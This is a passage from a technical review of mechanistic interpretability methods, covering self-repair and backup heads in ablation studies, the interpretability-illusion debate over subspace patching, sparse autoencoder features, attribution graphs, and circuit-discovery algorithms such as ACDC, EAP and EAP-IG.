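Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that later components oppose the signal even when nothing is ablated. They tested four models on true and false statements, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. They then varied the values of these core neurons on a scale from +1 (normal) to −1 (the value on the opposite statement) and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions responded.

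The contributions of 68 of the 81 components followed a straight line as the core signal weakened, and 52 of these rose steadily. A component that switches on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from opposing the right verdict by 5.7 to supporting it by 8.7 as the disturbance grew, so it could look like a suppressor or a backup depending on how much of the signal a researcher removes.

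This is good evidence against a switch, at least for this task and for components chosen because their weights favour or disfavour words like "true" and "lie". It is weaker evidence that self-repair is always released opposition. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a "counterweight" if its contribution rises as the signal falls, and seven of the ten IOI heads they could test qualify. But a head that contributes a little at first and more after the damage also qualifies, and Gong and colleagues measured this pattern in the eight IOI backups as a group.

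Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because replacing an activation with its value on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

Some opposition between layers is visible without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite directions and unrelated vectors score close to 0. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output, the next layer's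 correction changed roughly in proportion.

Ablating a layer in such a model probably also removes part of the next layer's correction, which would make the total effect smaller than the direct effect. But this pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI results.

Backup and released suppression can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effects of removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, the backup response grew and the suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so the backups seem to react to more than the loss of that input.

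### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers studied these problems long before researchers began ablating neural networks. The counterfactual theory of causation, associated with David Lewis, holds that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that ablation relies on this theory and therefore has the same problems.

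In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so by the counterfactual test neither rock is a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to the case where A and B both signal to C.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is called preemption, and Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of it. Mueller writes that a simple ablation would find the first cause and miss the second. But if the backup were perfect, ablation would miss both, because the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw. Researchers can detect name mover heads by ablation only because their backups are imperfect.

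Overdetermination is the harder problem, since nothing in the intact model indicates where to look, but it may also be rarer. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually each add something to the output, so removing any one of them changes it. Removing one has no effect at all only if a later component saturates, as C does.

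### Dependence that doesn't carry through

Mueller's other example shows that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been safe anyway.

Head A may strongly affect head B, and B may strongly affect the output, while removing A leaves the output unchanged. For instance, A might also trigger something that cancels B's effect. Joseph Halpern has given conditions that guarantee transitivity, meaning that if A causes B and B causes the output, then A causes the output. Transitivity holds, for example, if every path from A to the output runs through B and A can bring about every value B can take. Mueller thinks single heads and neurons will rarely meet such conditions,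 because many other components influence B and information can take many routes around it.

Researchers who measure effects only on a model's final output can miss components, as Mueller showed in a study of Pythia-70M. Given a numbered list with items 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". An earlier circuit for this behaviour included an SAE feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric. The new circuit contained features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. It also contained less helpful features, such as one for numbered citations. Measuring effects on intermediate components reveals how the model builds a signal, but it also produces a longer list of components that is harder to interpret.

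One definition counts a component as involved if removing it alone changes the metric by more than a threshold τ. A change that large shows that the component is involved under the stated conditions, but a smaller one doesn't rule out involvement, because the component may have a backup, share its work with another component or affect only intermediate steps. A more inclusive definition would count a component if removing it changes the metric by more than τ after the removal of *some* other set of components, which is how Wang and colleagues justified including the weakest heads in their circuit. But a component may meet this definition only in a network so damaged that the result is weak evidence about the intact one.

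### Removing components together

The obvious remedy is to remove components in groups. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. But this worked because the researchers already knew which heads to remove. An exhaustive search of GPT-2 small would have to test 487,344 sets of three heads, or about 3.8 trillion sets of eight.

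A greedy search, which at each step adds the component whose removal does the most damage to the set, takes far less computation. It can fail when no single removal has an effect, because all the candidates for the first step are then tied. Mueller also recommends adding denoising, which can find the parts of an OR circuit one at a time.

Measuring direct effects also takes little compute, and it finds the name movers despite their backups. But it can't find components that act only through others. The S-inhibition heads, for example, matter mainly because they affect where the name movers attend. Freezing also creates states that the model would never reach on its own. In the suppression example, B still subtracts 2 even though the signal it normally cancels is gone, which leaves the logit difference at −2.

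Gong and colleagues' own method looks for backups to a set of components that a researcher already knows:

score of a head = size of its ablation effect after removing the known set − size of its ablation effect in the intact model

With the three name movers as the known set, this takes two runs for each of the other 141 heads, plus two shared reference runs. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of heads, not the number of possible sets. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them.

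The 94% partly reflects agreement between similar methods, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues ran a more independent test on twelve cases, using prompts separate from those that produced the scores. They froze each head after the damage and measured how much repair was lost. The scores agreed with these measurements in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a known set to start from, which a researcher lacks when two components hide each other.

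### Searching for a replacement circuit

Another approach is to delete the whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) did this for a task that depends on whether a noun is animate. "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should end with something like a storm. The metric was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

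Punzo and colleagues used an automated method to rank the connections in four models and chose the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the gap between the two prompts. They then removed this circuit and searched the remaining connections again. In a second version, they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections. The table gives the share of the gap that each set recovered.

| Model | Original circuit | Everything except the top 20 | Best replacement without the top 20 | Best replacement without the whole circuit |
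|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.007% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 86% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.003% |

No strong replacement appeared in any model. The top 20 connections are unusually important, since removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections did far less damage and left at least 58% of the gap.

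However, the second search adds less than it seems to, because once the top 20 were removed, everything else together recovered only 1.4% to 5.6%, leaving little that could form a replacement. One likely reason is that the original circuits and their backups share early steps. The connection from the input to the first MLP block is among the highest-scoring, and a later backup would probably need it too, so deleting it would disable both the original circuit and the backup.

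The type of intervention may also matter. The deleted connections still carried a signal, which was their values from the prompt with the other verb. A backup that reacts to a missing signal might stay inactive when it receives a wrong one. Punzo and colleagues caution that a replacement could be spread over many more connections, or appear only with different data or a different objective. A fairer search for backups would leave the shared early steps in place and remove only the later components, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

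## Neurons, directions and sparse features as the unit of the claim

Most of the location claims so far name attention heads, MLP blocks or whole layers. Units this large usually serve many behaviours, as the overlap between Li and Subramani's circuits showed.

Smaller units have the opposite problem, because the model may spread one variable over many of them. If the order of two names slightly changes the activations of a hundred neurons, a search that removes one neuron at a time may find nothing.

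### What each intervention replaces

The figures in the table are for GPT-2 small.

| Unit | What the researcher replaces | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer, at one position | Everything the model has written there so far | The stream at other positions, where later heads can still find information |
| Attention layer or MLP block | Everything it adds to the stream | The outputs of earlier layers, which bypass it |
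| Attention head | One head's 64 numbers | The other eleven heads in the layer |
| Neuron | One number, which scales one fixed output vector | The other 3,071 neurons in the block |
| Direction | The part of the activation that lies along one line | Everything at right angles to that line |
| SAE feature | The amount of one learned direction in the autoencoder's sum | The other features and, if the researcher keeps it, the autoencoder's error |

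A neuron is a special case of a direction, one that runs along a single coordinate axis. To patch a direction v of length 1 from run A into run B, the researcher measures how far the two activations differ along v and adds that difference to B's activation:

patched = b + ((a − b) · v) v

Removing an SAE feature differs from removing its direction, because feature directions can overlap. Suppose an activation is 2d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing feature 1 subtracts 2d₁, but removing everything along d₁ subtracts 2.6d₁, because d₂ has a component of 0.6 along d₁.

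### A patch through a coordinate that never varies

Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. An activation with two coordinates, (h₁, h₂), illustrates this. h₁ is −1 or +1 depending on the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The output equals h₂, which is 0 on every input. The table shows the result of patching from the +1 run into the −1 run.

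| What the researcher copies | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two activations differ by (2, 0), which is a difference of √2 along the diagonal. Adding √2 times (1, 1)/√2 to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The activations differ only in h₁, but the patch adds half of that difference to h₂, giving h₂ a value it never has naturally.

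Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. Patching either one alone does nothing, so a search for the direction with the largest effect would choose a mixture of the two, and they prove that an equal mixture, the diagonal, works best. Patching the diagonal changes the output, but it would be false to conclude that the network uses the diagonal to pass information about the input to the output.

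### The direction in the layer 8 MLP block

MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, a block converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes the position signal (whether the recipient's name comes first or second) that the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send to the name movers. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best makes the model answer as if the names were in the other prompt's order. They ran the search on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block, both at the last token. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP block. Makelov and colleagues then tested the directions they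 found on new names and sentence templates.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Share of prompts where the model then gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
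| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100% would leave the model with no average preference between the names. Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the preference, but most of this effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the block's output by itself. Patching the whole block slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. Everything earlier layers compute at that position must pass through the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there instead of inside an MLP block.

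They also repeated the search after replacing the block's weights with random ones, scaled to give outputs of a similar size. The direction they found had a larger effect than the original. The block can therefore produce the effect without having learned anything about names, as long as it receives a stream that contains the information and writes to a stream that later heads read.

A second experiment used factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts, the researchers found MLP directions that changed the model's answer, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP block.

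These results can also be described another way: the MLP block might contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out, and a patch along one of them stops them from cancelling. The two diagonals in the two-coordinate example fit this description exactly. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely that so many strong signals would cancel almost perfectly. They argue that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all of those blocks took part in the task.

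### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about how a network represents information. Natural activations almost always vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part.

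To show this, Wu and colleagues used a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Everyone agrees that the signal passes through h₃. Patching h₃ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, the patch raised the output only to 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject h₃ even though it carries the signal.

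This calculation is flawed because the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and the vector that remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, the full effect, so h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result worse, but it improves the result. The small network is still a bad place to try the test. Its output is a single number, so every direction that affects the output has the same connected part, and the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes.

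Wu and colleagues' second objection is that intervening on the MLP direction made the model give the wrong name on only about 4% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in logit difference can mean very little. If a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves and the answer stays the same. That is true when the two names are almost equally likely, but here the average logit difference was about 3.3, so losing 46.7% of it cuts the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of nearly five. A single component can have an effect of this size without changing the answer.

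Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may produce only that one answer. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem.

Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on the attention heads of layer 8, and the results show that one variable can be spread widely across heads. No single head could switch the model's answer. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, mattered most, but intervening on both together switched the answer less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the whole attention layer's output. This measure counts only complete switches, so a head that scores 0% may still carry part of the information.

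The two groups report nearly the same measurements but disagree about what a successful patch shows. For the residual stream direction, Wu and colleagues report about 70% of answers switched, close to the original 74.8%, and for the MLP direction both groups report about 4%. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't discredit a direction. But the claim that GPT-2 small uses this MLP block to pass on the order of the names has little support, since patching the whole block doesn't help and random weights work at least as well. A location claim about a direction should therefore report the whole-block patch and the random-weights comparison alongside the patch of the direction itself.

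### Features depend on the autoencoder

Researchers who use SAE features don't have to search for a direction separately for each behaviour, because the autoencoder supplies a fixed list, though the list varies between autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

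Leask and colleagues took features from a larger autoencoder and added them to a smaller one, one at a time. If the smaller autoencoder then reconstructed activations better, the feature had supplied missing information, and if it did worse, the feature mostly duplicated something already there. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller autoencoder tended to help, so they used 0.7 as the cut-off for counting a feature as new.

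Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Lin and Liu put the unmatched share at about a third, which doesn't agree with this count. Size seems to matter much more than chance differences in training, since 94% of features had a close match between two autoencoders of the same size.

Leask and colleagues warned in an earlier version of the work, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024), that researchers may be using autoencoders that lack features crucial to the task they are studying. Even careful ablations of such an autoencoder's features can't find the missing ones.

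Larger autoencoders also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might learn all nine combinations and describe the blue square with a single feature, which training rewards because it favours sums with few terms. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder rewrote a feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. It explained 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so these decompositions are approximate.

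So there may be no such thing as *the* "blue" feature. Ablating "blue" in the small autoencoder affects every blue object, while ablating "blue square" in the large one affects only blue squares. If a researcher using the large autoencoder finds that no single feature matters much for blue objects, this may be because the autoencoder has split "blue" into three features. Researchers who make a location claim about a feature should therefore name the autoencoder, its size and the layer it was trained on.

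Lin and Liu go further and argue that attributing causal behaviour to individual features is unjustified without a canonical set of features. This is too strong for a location claim. If removing a direction lowers the metric, that effect holds whether or not another autoencoder would have found the direction. The researcher can't claim, however, that the direction is one of the model's own basic units.

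### The part the autoencoder misses

The part of an activation that the autoencoder's sum leaves out is the reconstruction error:

activation = constant vector + sum of (coefficient × feature direction) + error

In an invented example, an activation contributes 4 to the logit difference, with 2.5 from one feature, 1 from the other features and 0.5 from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If a researcher removes the feature and keeps the error, the contribution falls to 1.5, and the measured effect is 2.5. If the researcher instead replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's edited sum, the error is removed too, so the contribution falls to 1 and the feature seems responsible for 3.

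Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the edit that avoids this:

edited activation = activation + (new coefficient − old coefficient) × feature direction

The error stays where it was, so only the chosen feature changes, although the edited activation may still be an unnatural one.

### Sparse feature circuits

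Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat autoencoder error as a separate component. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. The features and errors add up to the original activations, so rewriting the model in terms of them doesn't change its output.

They then looked for the components behind subject-verb agreement. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric compared the log probabilities of "is" and "are". They estimated each component's patching effect from gradients, kept the components above a threshold, and replaced the rest with their average values. Keeping fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half of it required about 1,500 neurons.

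The errors accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A circuit that includes errors therefore contains important parts that nobody has interpreted. Comparing it with a circuit of neurons is also unfair, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because each error is a vector, while each neuron is a single number. Even with all the errors in place, ablating a few components of the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance.

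Marks and colleagues also put neurons at a disadvantage by defining them as any single coordinate of the vectors they studied, including the outputs of MLP blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead used the activations inside the MLP block, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits for subject-verb agreement about a hundred times smaller. With a better scoring method as well, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's performance, which is roughly the number of SAE features needed to do the same. Claims about neurons are also easier to test, because neurons have no reconstruction error. But Llama 3.1 8B is a different and much larger model than Pythia-70M, so these circuit sizes don't show how many neurons Pythia-70M would need.

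### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP blocks before tracing with a cross-layer transcoder, which they train to imitate the blocks using sparse features. For each prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. They then represent these effects in an attribution graph. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds such a graph by computing the direct effect of every active feature, error and input token on each later feature and on the output logits.

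The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to check it in the original model. They change the value of a feature, or a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen mention ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku that combined graphs with such interventions, on behaviours including planning and multi-step reasoning.

These checks support the claim that the features affect the output, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the graph. A change in the output doesn't show that the signal took the path the graph predicts, and the original MLP blocks may not compute their outputs the way the transcoder does. Reconstruction errors are also a problem because, according to the forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, they often carry a noticeable share of the causal influence, especially on complex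 or unusual prompts. Because the method freezes the attention weights, a basic graph also can't explain why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to cover this.

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a successful edit to a feature supports a causal claim about the edit, but doesn't by itself show how the unmodified model works. They rank evidence for a feature's role in three levels. The weakest is a change in behaviour without proper controls. A targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires controls for reconstruction error, counterfactual prompts that change the relevant meaning, and tests of other pathways. An intervention that keeps the reconstruction error in place and has suitable controls can be enough to support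 a location claim.

Arora and colleagues give an example of the moderate level that uses neurons instead of features. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer, "Austin", to 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as predicted, and changing any of the other groups except "state" also changed the top answer. But they chose the strength of each intervention separately, between -4 and 4 times a neuron's normal activation. Some of those values may be outside the neurons' normal range, so dormant pathways could cause part of the effect.

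## Searching for the set of components: circuit discovery

To find a set of components, researchers combine many tests of single components, using each result to choose the next test. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for IOI. They started at the output, found the attention heads that affect it directly, then found the earlier heads that affect those, and continued back towards the input. Later researchers automated the search, at first by testing every connection in turn and then by estimating the effects from gradients.

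### Tracing IOI back from the output

An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. The later head sets its attention weights by comparing the query vector at the current position with the key vector at each position it can attend to, and uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions. Changing the queries or keys changes where the head attends, and changing the values changes what it copies.

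Path patching measures how much one head (the sender) matters through one of these inputs to later heads (the receivers):

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt again. Give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its saved IOI output, while the MLP blocks and normalisation recompute.
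3. Record the input that the receivers would get in this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, changing only that input, and let everything after the receivers recompute.

The effect of the path is the change in logit difference in the last run. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 sentence pairs. The table shows the paths they tested and the 26 heads they found, grouped into seven classes.

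| Where the path leads | Heads found | Class | Separate evidence about function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover | They copy the name they attend to |
| The logits | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover | They lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | Without their signal, the name movers attend more to "John" |
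| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token | In random text, they attend to earlier copies of the current token |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | They help continue repeated random sequences |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Duplicate token (0.10) and induction (5.8, 5.9) | Similar attention patterns, but less clear |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | In random text, they attend to the previous token more than any other heads do |
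| The logits, after removing the name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup name mover | Mixed behaviour |

The search produced only the first two columns. The class names rest on other experiments, mostly on attention patterns and on how the heads behave in random text, and some of this evidence is thin. For lack of time, the researchers did not check the weights of the duplicate token heads to confirm what they copy. They also report that the induction heads play an unusual role in IOI, passing information about a position to the S-inhibition heads instead of predicting the next token, and they did not work out how. The role of head 9.7 is even less certain, because the main text describes it as copying the second "John" while an appendix says that it writes negatively. In either case, the head still affects the logits once the name movers are removed, so it belongs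 on the list.

A search by hand also depends on which paths the researchers choose to follow. Wang and colleagues traced only the queries of the name movers. They reasoned that the values only carry the names, and that the keys probably contain little information about the task because the right name comes early in the sentence. They did not intervene on MLP blocks during the search, so they could have missed a head that matters mainly through its input to an early MLP block.

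### ACDC: testing every edge

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works on the graph of edges between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. For example, a head in layer 9 receives 118 earlier outputs through each of these three inputs, which makes 354 edges.

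1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from a corrupted prompt. Leave all earlier deletions in place.
4. If this increases the divergence from the full model's output by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
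5. Repeat for every other edge. The edges that remain are the circuit.

The divergence is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

KL(full, circuit) = sum over tokens of p_full × log(p_full / p_circuit)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The deletion rule is then

delete the edge if KL(full, circuit without the edge) − KL(full, current circuit) < τ

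The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, not the total. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on Pythia-410M with a threshold of about 0.00025. It deleted all but 3,444 of the 80,581 edges, and the final divergence was 0.285, more than a thousand times the threshold. (Their paper gives the rule as a limit on the divergence itself, which these figures rule out.)

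Because deletions accumulate, ACDC can find edges that separate tests miss. In an OR circuit, where a signal from either A or B is enough, ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, then keeps the other because deleting both breaks the behaviour. The resulting circuit therefore contains only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the order of testing. ACDC keeps an edge because deleting it impaired the behaviour, but that test took place in a network that had already lost many other edges.

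The threshold strongly affects what ACDC finds. On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, but none were negative name movers. At 0.00398, the circuit had 443 edges and included negative name movers, along with several heads not among those 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

The resulting circuit also depends on the choice of metric. If ACDC is set to keep the logit difference high, deleting a negative name mover counts as an improvement, and Conmy and colleagues found that no threshold recovered these heads. Some of the resulting circuits had a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, so they describe the model poorly even though they score higher on the task.

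Conmy and colleagues measured ACDC's accuracy by how well it separated the edges of published circuits from other edges. The scores in the table are areas under a curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the war ends in a later year. In the Docstring task, a small four-layer model predicts variable names in Python documentation.

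| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

Corrupted activations with KL divergence did best on all three tasks, but this isn't a general rule. On two toy transformers that other researchers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations. The toy transformers are the only cases where the correct circuit is known for certain. Researchers found the other reference circuits by hand in earlier studies, and Conmy and colleagues warn that these probably include extra edges and miss important ones. Their IOI reference has 1,041 edges, partly because they connected every head in one class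 to every head in the classes it feeds.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model once for every edge it tests. The nine-head IOI search took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, but it used only 50 sentences and treated each head as having a single input, which cuts the number of edges by about two thirds. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran larger searches, which took up to 3.5 hours for one circuit in Pythia-1B and about 736 GPU-hours for all 75 circuits, including the runs to choose thresholds.

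### Estimating the effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. If the metric m is roughly a straight line between the two values, then

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × gradient of m at a

This estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor series. For an activation with many entries, the multiplication is a dot product. If a is 2, a′ is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated effect of patching in a′ is (0.5 − 2) × 0.8 = −1.2.

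One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network, so a clean run, a corrupted run and a backward pass are enough to score all the components. The same three passes also score every edge:

score of edge u → v = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · gradient of m with respect to the input of v

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a search called edge attribution patching (EAP). It ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k. EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks tested (IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring).

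EAP estimated patching effects poorly. On Docstring, where the model was small enough to patch every edge, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. EAP may still pick out the right edges, because a ranking can be useful even when the sizes are wrong. But agreement with a published circuit is limited evidence that it does, since published circuits also contain errors.

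### When the gradient is zero

The estimate can miss a component completely. For example, suppose the metric is min(a, 1), which rises with the activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, and suppose the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted activation is 0.

- True effect: min(0, 1) − min(3, 1) = −1
- Attribution patching: the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0

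The component is responsible for the entire metric but gets a score of 0. Taking the gradient at the corrupted value instead gives (0 − 3) × 1 = −3, which is three times too large. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by this average gives the correct score, (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used this averaging, called integrated gradients, to improve EAP. The resulting method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. The paper used five steps, which in the example above would be at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the estimate would be −0.6, which is inexact but far better than 0.

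EAP-IG also differs from the example in that it blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and lets the later activations change as a result. The average gradient for an edge therefore reflects changes throughout the model and need not equal the effect of patching that edge alone. Marks and colleagues' method for sparse feature circuits blends each component's own activations instead. According to Hanna and colleagues, this method takes longer than EAP-IG in deep models and performs about as well.

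EAP-IG also makes it possible to use KL divergence. At the clean prompt, the divergence compares the unpatched model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum and the gradient is zero for every edge. EAP would therefore score them all as irrelevant.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods by faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's metric when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They tested GPT-2 small on six tasks, and the differences were largest for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received nothing from the clean prompt. After the researchers removed such dead ends, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. EAP also missed the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, while EAP-IG gave that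 edge a high score.

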